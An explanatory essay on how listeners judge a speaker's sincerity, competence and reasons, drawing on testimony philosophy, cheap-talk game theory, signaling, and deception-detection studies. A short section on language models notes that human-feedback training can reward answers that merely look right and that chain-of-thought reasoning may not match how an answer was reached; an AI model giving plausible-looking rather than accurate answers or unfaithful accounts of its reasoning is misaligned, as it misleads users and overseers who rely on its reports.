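# Judging Sincerity and Reasoning from Conversation, and Why Fluent Speakers Are Over-Trusted

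## What a listener tries to learn from a conversation

People get much of what they know from what others tell them, such as the history of a used car, the date of a meeting or the reason a colleague left. Philosophers call this testimony, by which they mean any serious assertion made to tell someone something, whether or not in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains why a speaker's word alone looks like weak ground for a belief, since speakers can lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly. So listeners judge the speaker as well as the statement, and they do much of this in conversation. After talking for half an hour, people often feel sure that the other person is honest and that they understand why that person thinks as they do. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have studied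 how far conversation can justify this confidence, and why articulate, assured speakers might inspire more of it than they deserve.

A listener can learn some things from a conversation without trusting the speaker. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) illustrate the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between showing something and meaning it with their own example of a seashell. If the speaker takes the shell out of a pocket, the listener can see it and needs no trust. A speaker who only says that there is a shell in the pocket gives the listener one reason to believe it, which is the speaker's word. A logical argument is closer to showing the shell, since a listener who follows the steps accepts the conclusion because it follows, whoever is speaking. Sperber and colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental checks by which listeners decide whom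 and what to believe, and they separate checks on the source from checks on the content.

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener has to check the source. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, thought that God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear, and that trust therefore needs no further defense. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects a blanket right to trust speakers. She argues that a listener should always assess the speaker to some extent, although trustworthiness can sometimes be the default verdict when nothing counts against it. Sperber and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing listeners to pedestrians on a crowded street, who can walk among strangers without fear because nearly everyone is paying some attention to where the others are going.

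### Four questions that come apart

A good conversation can seem to answer four questions at once.

- Does the speaker believe what they say? This is sincerity.
- Is it true? This is accuracy.
- Does the speaker know the subject? This is competence.
- Are the stated reasons the ones that moved the speaker? If they are, the speaker has given a faithful explanation.

Most accounts of credibility use a shorter list. According to *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Aristotle thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will, and in the 1950s a group of persuasion researchers at Yale reduced credibility to expertness and trustworthiness. For Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it with this particular audience. None of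 these lists includes the speaker's reasons. That is sensible if the listener only wants a fact, since a correct diagnosis is useful however the doctor arrived at it. Reasons matter when the listener wants to know what the speaker will do next, or whether the doctor will be right about the next patient.

Suppose a neighbor says that the last train leaves at 11:40, which was true until the timetable changed last week. The neighbor is sincere but wrong. A listener could discover the error by checking the timetable, but not by watching the neighbor's face.

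The opposite case is a liar who turns out to be right. The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, and his guards want to know where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that he is in the cemetery, where Gris happens to be. On the traditional definition, a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Ibbieta therefore lied, even though the guards learned the truth from him. Some writers, and many dictionaries, also require a lie to be false. The traditional definition is more useful here because it separates what the speaker believes from what is true.

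A speaker can also be sincere in this narrow sense without being candid. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and she believes it, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers use the term "paltering" for misleading someone with a statement one believes to be true. John could correctly judge that Mary believes what she said and still wrongly conclude that she hasn't seen Valentino.

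A speaker's competence doesn't always match the accuracy of what they say. A tourist may guess the road to the station correctly, and a mechanic with thirty years' experience may misdiagnose an engine. Competence also covers a narrower range than people tend to assume. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell, because her interests are different even though her knowledge is the same. Ideally, a listener would adjust trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but that takes mental effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people commonly rely on a general impression of the person instead.

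An honest person can also give the wrong reasons for a decision. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant and sincerely says the applicant lacked experience, when the deciding factor was the applicant's resemblance to a colleague the manager once disliked. The manager has not lied, and the applicant may really have lacked experience. But the explanation is not faithful to how the manager decided, and anyone who used it to predict the manager's next hire would get it wrong. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons without intending to deceive.

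### The speaker who does not care

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a kind of speaker who is neither honest nor lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he must have a view of the fact he is replacing and make his falsehood fit the facts around it. The bullshitter picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, without caring whether it is true. He misrepresents what he is up to, because listeners suppose he is trying to describe how things are.

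Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. A job candidate who knows nothing about the firm's strategy might improvise two minutes of confident generalities about it, all of them correct. This is a problem for the interviewer, who hears the answer but cannot observe how the candidate came up with it. Frankfurt does not count all loose talk as bullshit, though. In a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion or sex to find out how it feels to voice them, and nobody pretends to be committed to what they say.

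Frankfurt at first distinguished bullshit from lying, but he later granted that the two can overlap, as when advertisers who do not care about the truth happen to know that their claim is false. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, look for the boundary using two everyday lies. Jerry would rather stay home and watch television, so he declines a dinner invitation by saying that he is dining with his mother. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to a man on his way to Chicago, so she tells him that it is always raining there at this time of year, though she believes the opposite. In earlier work, Stokke and Fallis held that a seller like Louise is only lying, because she wants her customer to settle on a particular answer about the weather. They now propose asking what each speaker would have said, and why, had they believed the claim. Louise would have said the same thing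 for the same reason, to sell the umbrella. If Jerry really had been due at his mother's, he would have said so because it was true. By this test, Louise is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying.

Stokke and Fallis raise the objection that Louise, too, might have mentioned the rain because it was true. They answer that she still would not have been trying to inform anyone about the weather. That seems right for some sellers but not for others. Either way, the test depends on what a speaker would have said if they had believed something else, which a listener cannot observe in a single conversation.

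### Words for how a speaker comes across

Listeners can't observe a speaker's beliefs, knowledge or motives, so they infer them from signs. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes cues, demeanor and content. A cue is a specific behavior that an observer could count or time, such as a glance away, a speech error or the number of details in a story. Demeanor is the impression that many cues make together, such as confidence, friendliness or nervousness. Content is the meaning of the words, and judging it takes knowledge of the context. A cue is diagnostic if it occurs at different rates in lies and truths, or in reliable and unreliable speakers. Many cues that are easy to notice are not diagnostic.

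A particular person's demeanor can also mislead listeners. Levine's examples include honest autistic people who come across as deceptive, and Levine himself, who has no visual memory and so could not honestly give a visually detailed account of something he had witnessed. An interviewer who took visual detail as a sign of truth would find him less credible because of how his memory works.

Fluency has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It ordinarily means the smoothness of speech or prose, but psychologists also use "processing fluency" for the ease a listener or reader feels in taking in a message. A false statement can be fluent in both senses. Polished delivery often makes a message feel easier to take in, but a well-delivered lecture can still be hard to follow, and a clumsy sentence can be easy to understand because its wording is familiar.

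Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated speaker is 80% sure of each of a hundred claims, about eighty are true. Listeners can be well or poorly calibrated too. Someone who feels certain of having spotted a liar should be right nearly every time, but Street, who studies how people judge lies, puts people's accuracy only marginally above chance. Street also describes the truth bias, a robust tendency to take what others say at face value. "Bias" here means a tendency in one direction, which need not be a mistake. Levine argues that presuming honesty makes sense when most communication is honest most of the time, even though it means occasionally being deceived.

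### How far a cue should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising an opinion in the light of evidence, settles how much weight a sign deserves. It is simplest in odds. Odds of 4 to 1 that a speaker is honest mean four chances of honesty for every one of dishonesty, or a probability of 80%. Write H for "the speaker is honest" and E for the sign that the listener observes. Then

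odds(H after E) = [P(E if H) ÷ P(E if not H)] × odds(H before E)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the speaker is honest than if dishonest. The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

The odds that a claim is true depend on both how likely it was beforehand and how strong the new evidence is. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000. Certain features of the eye occur in 70% of people who have the condition and 7% of those who do not, a likelihood ratio of 10. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds from about 1:15,000 to about 1:1,500.

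A conversational cue can be weak evidence because honest and dishonest speakers show it at similar rates, which makes its likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 60% of honest speakers and 50% of dishonest ones answer an awkward question without hesitating. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. A listener who began undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to 1.2 to 1 on hearing a prompt answer, which is a probability of about 55% that the speaker is honest. One who was already 80% sure should move from 4 to 1 to 4.8 to 1, or about 83%. If the speaker hesitates, the ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, and the undecided listener should drop to about 44%. None of these shifts would justify changing a decision in most ordinary dealings. A listener can still overrate the cue, because most honest speakers in the example answer promptly, and someone who has noticed this may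 never ask how many dishonest ones do too.

Adding more cues helps less than a listener might hope. Even if the cues were independent, an undecided listener would need seventeen of them, each with a ratio of 1.2 and all pointing the same way, to become more than 95% confident. But they are not independent, because, as Levine stresses, cues come in bundles. A listener who notes both the prompt answer and the relaxed posture may be counting one thing twice.

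The likelihood ratio also depends on what the listener is trying to learn. If, for example, 90% of people who know a field use its technical terms correctly, compared with 30% of people who don't, then correct usage has a ratio of 3 as evidence of competence. Its ratio as evidence of sincerity may be exactly 1, because a dishonest expert can use the terms as correctly as an honest one. Correct usage may therefore give the listener no reason to believe that the expert means what they say, even though it is evidence that the expert knows the field.

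### When the speaker is a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is trained on large amounts of text to produce language. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes the training in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm runs through an immense number of examples and adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model for use. One post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that fit human preferences and penalizes those that do not. This reward favors accuracy when the people giving feedback can tell right answers from wrong ones, and otherwise favors whatever looks right to them. For tasks such as mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that they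 can verify are correct.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle, using examples adapted from real AI responses. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A system without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube", then explains line by line how well a sugar cube fits. A system with one considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering "coffee bean". Its reasoning is slightly garbled, since it calls the pencil and the candle good fits for reasons that count against them, so the wrong answer has the neater explanation.

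The question of sincerity is the hardest to apply to language models, because philosophers dispute whether a model believes anything. The question about reasons applies well, and in one respect it is easier to study in a model than in a person, because a researcher can give the model the same problem again with one detail changed and see what it would have answered.

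## Theory: what talk can reveal when the speaker wants to be believed

Speakers who know which signs listeners trust can produce them on purpose. The likelihood ratio of a sign then depends on what each kind of speaker wants and what they must give up to produce it. Economists study this with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. They call a message "cheap talk" when it requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Much of ordinary conversation is cheap talk, including most of what people say about their own motives.

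### A speaker with a known bias

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of cheap talk. Imagine an adviser who knows how much a city should spend on a bridge, and a mayor who has to decide. Call the right amount t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the amount the mayor spends y. The mayor wants y to equal t. The adviser likes bridges and wants y to equal t + b, where b is a bias that both of them know about. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through an easy case, in which the mayor at first thinks every value of t equally likely and each person's loss is the squared distance from what they wanted:

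mayor's loss = (y − t)²

adviser's loss = (y − t − b)²

With these losses, the mayor should always spend the average of the values of t she still considers possible. If she hears nothing useful, that average is 0.5.

The adviser cannot credibly report t itself, because he would add b to his figure if the mayor took it at face value, and add b twice if she subtracted b to correct for this. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that his advice need not be worthless, because talk can have meaning without having a precise meaning. If the mayor only ever responds in one of two ways, for example, the only exaggeration open to the adviser might be bigger than he wants.

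Let him say just "low" or "high", depending on whether t is below or above some threshold c. On hearing "low", the mayor spends c/2, the middle of the lower range. On hearing "high", she spends (c + 1)/2. The adviser will use the words honestly only if he is indifferent between them when t is exactly c, which means that his ideal amount at that point, c + b, must lie halfway between the two responses:

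c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and the mayor spends 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that t is 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "low". At t = 0.35 he would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he says "high". Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither person could do better by changing strategy alone. A threshold of 0.5 would not work. The mayor would spend 0.25 or 0.75, and an adviser who knew that t was 0.45 would want 0.55, so he would say "high" when the truth was "low". "High" has to cover a wide enough range that saying it falsely would make the mayor spend far more than the adviser wants.

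The threshold reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, the only equilibrium is what game theorists call babbling, in which the mayor ignores the adviser and spends 0.5 whatever he says. With smaller biases, more than two messages may be possible. Lecture slides by Dean (2017), also titled *Cheap Talk*, show in effect that, with a bias of b, n different messages can be credible only if 2b × n × (n − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows two messages at most, while 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven.

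Vagueness leaves the adviser worse off too. With a bias of 0.1, the mayor's average loss is about 0.083 if she hears nothing, 0.031 if she hears "low" or "high", and zero if she knows t. The adviser's average losses in the same cases are 0.093, 0.041 and 0.010. He would do better on average if he could commit to reporting t exactly, but he can't, because once he knows t he always gains by overstating it slightly, and the mayor knows this.

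How the adviser speaks makes no difference in this model. Any adviser can say "high" without penalty, and can say it eloquently, so a moving speech in favor of the bridge should affect the mayor exactly as much as the single word. The gap between their interests limits her trust. The model assumes she knows how large that gap is, but a real mayor may have to guess.

People in laboratory experiments follow this theory only partly. The survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) reports that speakers convey less as interests diverge, but usually more than the theory allows. Cai and Wang ran games, some with interests so far apart that talk should have conveyed nothing, and found that senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than was in their own interests. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers knew whether an asset was of low,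 medium or high quality and could describe it to buyers in those words. Buyers often believed inflated descriptions and bid more than the asset was worth. They knew what the sellers stood to gain, and the sellers had no chance to charm them, so their excess trust can't have come from fluency, though fluency could still add to it.

### What makes talk informative again

Talk is easiest to believe when the speaker and listener share interests. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm, Rayco, with one job that demands high ability and another in which an able person would get bored and do badly. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco doesn't. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she can tell Rayco how able she is, and it can believe her because lying would get her the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she would claim high ability whether or not she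 had it, so Rayco would learn nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. To apply this test, a listener has to work out why the speaker would want to be believed, which doesn't require reading her face or voice.

Promises have to pass a second test, which is whether the speaker would still want to keep them once the listener believed them. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to, so that the friend can join her, passes both tests. A business partner who promises to work hard but would gain by slacking, whatever the other partner does, passes neither.

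Costless messages can also be informative when the two sides' interests conflict on one point. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8% to 12% lower than other items did, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A round asking price costs nothing to post, yet buyers seem to take it as a sign that the seller will accept less for a quick sale. Every seller would like a high price, but patient sellers are less willing to give up money to sell quickly. They therefore have no wish to send this signal, which keeps it reliable.

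When interests conflict more sharply, penalties can help because only the liar faces them. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of the framed degree in a doctor's office. The doctor would face large penalties for a false credential, so a patient can reasonably assume that the degree is real, although it doesn't prove that she is a good doctor. Reputation can also deter lying, because a liar who is caught loses business. Suppose a lie would earn a car dealer $500 and customers discover one such lie in ten. Lying loses money on average only if being caught costs the dealer more than $5,000. A village garage that depends on regular customers may well lose that much, but a dealer who sells to tourists may not. Reputation also doesn't deter lies that nobody can discover, such as a false account of why the dealer recommended one car over another.

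Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies speakers who can lie but face some downside for doing so. These speakers still exaggerate, and a listener who expects this can correct for much of the exaggeration. The correction fails at the top of the scale, where speakers of differing quality all make the highest claims. Job references may be an example, since readers can't use the word "outstanding" to identify the best candidates once it is applied to most of them.

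When listeners can check a claim, they don't have to rely on the speaker's word. In Sobel's example, a pianist with a piano in the room can prove that she has a certain level of skill by playing at that level, but she can't prove that she is no better, since she might be holding back. When everyone wants to look good, this one-sided proof is enough to bring out the truth. The best pianist plays to avoid being taken for average. The listener then knows that anyone who declines is not the best, so the second best has a reason to play, and so on until declining to play counts as an admission of low skill. The argument requires that the listener knows a demonstration was possible, that nobody can fake one, and that everyone agrees on what counts as better. Used-car buyers reason similarly when they become suspicious of a seller who has "lost" the service records. Questioners can also withhold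 checkable facts until the other person has committed to a story, a technique known as strategic use of evidence.

### Whether eloquence can be a costly signal

Some signals are believable because they are costly to send. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used a numerical example to explain how this could work for education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Acquiring y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise is less than the cost for the less productive workers if the requirement is above 1, but it exceeds the cost for the more productive workers as long as the requirement is below 2. Any requirement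 between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if education does not make them more productive.

Education sorts workers only because it costs some of them less than others. If it cost them all the same, either all of them would get it or none would, and the employer could not tell them apart. A signal can be very expensive and still not reveal a quality that doesn't make it cheaper to send.

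Eloquence might pass this test as a sign of ability. Suppose that a polished talk on pension funds takes two hours to prepare for someone who knows the subject and twenty for someone who doesn't. If impressing the audience is worth five hours' work, only people who know the subject will prepare one, and polish is a sign of knowledge. But suppose two advisers know the subject equally well, and one recommends the fund she thinks best while the other recommends the fund that pays him a commission. Each needs two hours, so the audience can infer from the polish that both understand pensions, but not which of them to trust. If the commission is large, the second adviser has more reason to practise, and polish might even count slightly against him.

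Telling the truth could take less effort than lying when the liar has to invent something on the spot. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes while they decided what to tell a receiver. The senders' pupils dilated more when the deception was larger, which could be a sign of mental effort or of guilt. So an unrehearsed lie may well be harder to deliver smoothly than an unrehearsed truth. But rehearsal removes much of that difference, as it does for a salesman who gives the same pitch forty times a week. Honest speakers also hesitate, such as a witness who is trying to get a date right.

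Eloquence is also a weak sign of ability because it comes more easily to people who know their subject, but also to native speakers, trained actors and anyone who went to a school with a debating society. A listener trying to judge whether a speaker understands pensions may end up judging the speaker's schooling instead. A confident tone is even easier to produce because it needs no preparation, yet listeners often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

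With language models, the written version of this signal takes almost no effort to produce, and economists have measured some of the effects on hiring. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications were closely tailored to the job, but only before language models arrived. When the economists simulated a market in which written applications carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied a platform that gave workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Once the tool was available, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by about half, and employers relied more on applicants'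 work histories. Both results fit Spence's account, since tailored writing had been informative because it took effort that better workers were more willing to make, and it became less informative when that effort was no longer needed. Employers on these platforms also seem to have noticed the change fairly quickly, which counts in favor of listeners' judgment.

### Vigilance, and whether people are gullible

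People listen to each other even though talk is easy to abuse. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, gives an evolutionary explanation in the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Senders would evolve to stop sending if they didn't gain, and receivers would evolve to stop listening if they were regularly harmed, much as animals living in dark caves lose their sight.

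Mercier thinks that our ancestors started out suspicious and became more open to what others told them, whereas the common picture is of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly became more suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. Humans accept far more information from each other than any other ape does, and on Mercier's account they can do so because they check it. He calls this combination open vigilance. Children start checking early. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which sixteen-month-olds noticed when someone used a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds tried to correct statements they believed to be false.

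Mercier's evidence about adults comes partly from experiments with logical puzzles that have a provably correct answer. Most people get these puzzles wrong and are sure they are right, but they readily change their minds when someone shows them the argument for the correct answer. Studies of political and medical beliefs show a similar but weaker effect. Psychologists once gave much attention to a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthened it. Mercier knows of about two documented cases, compared with dozens or perhaps hundreds of experiments in which good arguments and trusted sources changed people's beliefs in the expected direction.

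Mercier explains apparent gullibility by distinguishing intuitive from reflective beliefs. People act on intuitive beliefs without further thought. For example, a man whose wife says she is at home will go there to see her. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently but do very little about them. An employee who really discovers that the boss is shredding evidence tends to keep quiet out of fear. People who believe in a grand conspiracy because of internet videos often announce it to everyone, although this would be dangerous if murderous plotters were in charge. Mercier concludes that many absurd beliefs are better evidence of whose company people enjoy than of how easily they are fooled.

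This is a useful corrective, but it has several weak points. The evolutionary argument shows only that listening must have benefited people on average. Listeners could still overrate a particular cue, such as fluent delivery, if the losses were small compared with the gains from listening. The argument also concerns the conditions in which people evolved, when most speakers were acquaintances with reputations to lose, unlike a caller who will never ring again. The distinction between two kinds of belief can be used to explain away almost any counterexample, since a foolish belief that doesn't affect behavior can always be labelled reflective. Beliefs that lead people to refuse vaccines do affect behavior, so Mercier needs another explanation for them. He argues that injecting a healthy baby with material from a disease seems wrong to some people in every society, and that they pick up whatever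 justification is circulating locally. The rumor that vaccines cause autism would then be more a result of their reluctance than its cause.

The laboratory evidence on cheap talk is harder to reconcile with the idea that listeners check their sources effectively. The buyers who overbid for bad assets acted on what they heard and lost money. Street's finding that people are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths raises the same problem. Mercier can reply that real vigilance depends mainly on whether a claim is plausible and who is making it, and that experiments with strangers remove those cues. That reply seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that listeners lack their main defenses when they talk with a stranger about something they know little about.

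Mercier gives the example of gazelles, some of which respond to a pack of wild dogs by leaping on the spot. The dogs give up on them, because a sick or injured gazelle could not jump like that, and this makes the signal work even between complete enemies. A listener judging a speaker who wants to be believed has no comparable signal in a good sentence, because a dishonest person can produce one too.

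### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks what a layperson should do when two apparent experts disagree. The layperson cannot judge their premises and may not be able to follow their reasoning, but Goldman suggests that a debate between them can still help. If one expert answers each of the other's points, and the other leaves many points unanswered, the layperson has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the layperson relies on how the exchange went, without being able to say whether any particular argument was sound.

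The strength of this evidence again depends on a likelihood ratio. Suppose, hypothetically, that laypeople would name the better expert as the winner in 60% of such debates. The ratio is then 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, so a listener who began undecided should end up 60% confident that the winner is the better expert. That is useful if nothing better is available, but a one-sided debate tends to leave listeners much more confident than that.

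The figure could also be lower for some pairs of experts. Goldman sees some value in quick, smooth replies, which suggest that a speaker has met the objections before, but he warns that polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses look better informed than they are. Under Spence's test, knowing more makes a debate easier to win, but so does debating for a living. A research chemist who faces a professional advocate may know far more and still lose. A careful expert may also be at a disadvantage because an answer like "it depends on the dose" is slower than "no".

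Goldman's other kinds of evidence depend less on performance. One is agreement among further experts. He argues that the number who agree is weak evidence by itself, because people who follow a guru will agree with the guru whether or not the guru is right. Ten doctors who have each examined a patient offer more support than ten who have read the same colleague's notes. Another is the judgment of those who certify expertise, which laypeople see in the form of degrees, licenses and professional standing. A third is evidence of interests and biases, which correspond to b in the cheap-talk model. A layperson can often find this evidence, for instance by asking who paid for a study, but it helps less when both experts have something to gain.

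Track records are probably the best evidence on Goldman's list. Goldman argues that laypeople can use them, even though judging an expert's past claims might seem to take the same knowledge as judging current ones, because laypeople can later check some claims they couldn't assess at first. Almost nobody can work out when the next solar eclipse will be visible from a given town, but on the day anyone there can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell whether one works after a repair. Weather forecasters and plumbers build up records of this kind. Historians and many consultants build them up slowly or not at all, so laypeople have to rely on weaker evidence in those fields.

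### Declining to be convinced

The blogger Scott Alexander draws a more radical conclusion in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and thought he was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and he changed his mind this way several more times. He broke out of the cycle by reading other cranks. They argued about as well as Velikovsky did, but their theories contradicted his and one another's, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. He decided to accept what archaeology professors said and not let anything else persuade him.

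Alexander's experience counts against Goldman's use of debate, at least for readers who read one side at a time. Each author seemed to have beaten the previous one, so Alexander's impression of who had won depended on whom he had read most recently.

Alexander justifies his policy with Bayes' rule. If a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing the argument shouldn't change the listener's mind. The rule is correct, but the condition doesn't always hold. It clearly doesn't hold for Mercier's logical puzzles, where people can follow each step for themselves. It is more plausible for revisionist history, partly because thousands of people have odd theories about the ancient world, and the ones who find a publisher and a following are likely to be the ones who argue best. Alexander limits his policy in a similar way, saying that he still trusts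 his own reasoning in most cases and sets it aside for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people are usually right to resist being argued into strange beliefs, because otherwise any smooth-talking politician or businessman could talk them into anything.

The same habit also blocks correction, because a person who ignores all clever arguments against the accepted view will also ignore the one that is right. If everybody did this, a mistaken consensus would never change. Alexander concedes this. He says that people who never learned this kind of helplessness are more likely to become cranks or extremists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and spread the word until others start to consider it. This suggests a division of labor, in which a few people follow arguments wherever they lead and the rest wait to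 see which ones hold up under expert scrutiny. It works only if the experts are themselves open to argument, which outsiders can't easily judge.

Alexander's policy also advises people both to keep their existing opinions and to defer to the establishment, which can conflict. A law student who commented on the essay brought up the American eugenics movement. In 1927, in *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed the state to sterilize people against their will. The student, who had researched the history, found that nearly everyone involved had legal and scientific arguments that were very convincing at the time. The only dissenting justice, Pierce Butler, was a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. Someone who held on to an older moral conviction despite the arguments would have sided with Butler, while someone who deferred to the most respected scientists and judges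 of the day might well have sided with the majority.

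## Laboratory tests of judging lies by watching and listening

A dishonest speaker can easily choose convincing words, but may have less control over face, voice and hands. If lying reliably made people stammer or fidget in ways they couldn't suppress, listeners could use those signs to detect lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, quote Freud's claim that nobody can keep a secret, because a person whose lips are silent chatters with his fingertips. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed this idea into a theory, which predicted that the legs and feet would reveal the most and the face the least, because people have more reason to control their faces and are better at it. American courts make a related assumption when they tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanor.

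### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test the idea by filming people, often college students, who either tell the truth or lie about something such as an opinion or an event they witnessed. Other people watch the recordings and judge which statements are lies. Bond and DePaulo collected every English-language study of this kind that they could find, which came to 206 documents from 1941 to 2005. They left out studies in which the judges knew the speakers, had special training or used a lie detector, which left 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges assessed 16 strangers, each of whom spoke once for a little under a minute. Half the statements were usually lies, so guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time.

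The judges were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Average scores by study ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one in seven were above 60%, and the extreme results came from studies with few judgments. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) make the same point about the number of judgments in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*. They add that an experiment with only a few speakers may not replicate even if it has many judges, because speakers vary more than judges do.

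Bond and DePaulo object to describing this performance as simply bad. The average advantage over guessing is about 0.4 standard deviations of judges' scores, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But this only means that people beat chance consistently, not that they can reliably tell whether a particular statement is a lie.

### What a verdict is worth

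Outside the laboratory, liars rarely make up half of all speakers. Suppose that 10% of statements are lies, and that a listener performs as Bond and DePaulo's judges did. Out of 1,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the listener will identify 47 of them. The listener will also mistake 39% of the 900 true statements, or 351, for lies. About 12% of the listener's 398 accusations will therefore be correct.

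The same arithmetic gives the following results for other shares of lies.

| Share of statements that are lies | All verdicts correct | "Lie" verdicts correct | "Truth" verdicts correct | Correct if the listener believes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 91% | 90% |
| 25% | 58% | 29% | 78% | 75% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% | 11% | 10% |

In the first row, a verdict of "lie" raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 10% to 12%, and a verdict of "truth" raises the chance that it is true from 90% to 91%. A verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of 47 ÷ 39, or about 1.2. A listener who judged every statement true would be right far more often than one who tried to tell the difference, but would never catch a liar.

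The table assumes that people detect the same percentage of lies no matter how common lying is. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because listeners have some sense of where to expect deception. Liars also have some sense of where listeners expect it, and should prefer to lie where people are trusting.

Levine (2014) built truth-default theory around the tendency to believe. According to the theory, people don't normally weigh up whether a statement is honest and then decide that it is. They presume honesty without thinking about it, which makes communication efficient, and stop only when something gives them a reason to. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, adds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so the average number of lies per person exaggerates how much most people lie. He calls the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies the veracity effect. With his colleague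 Hee Sun Park, he expressed overall accuracy as a sum, which is also how the second column of the table works:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

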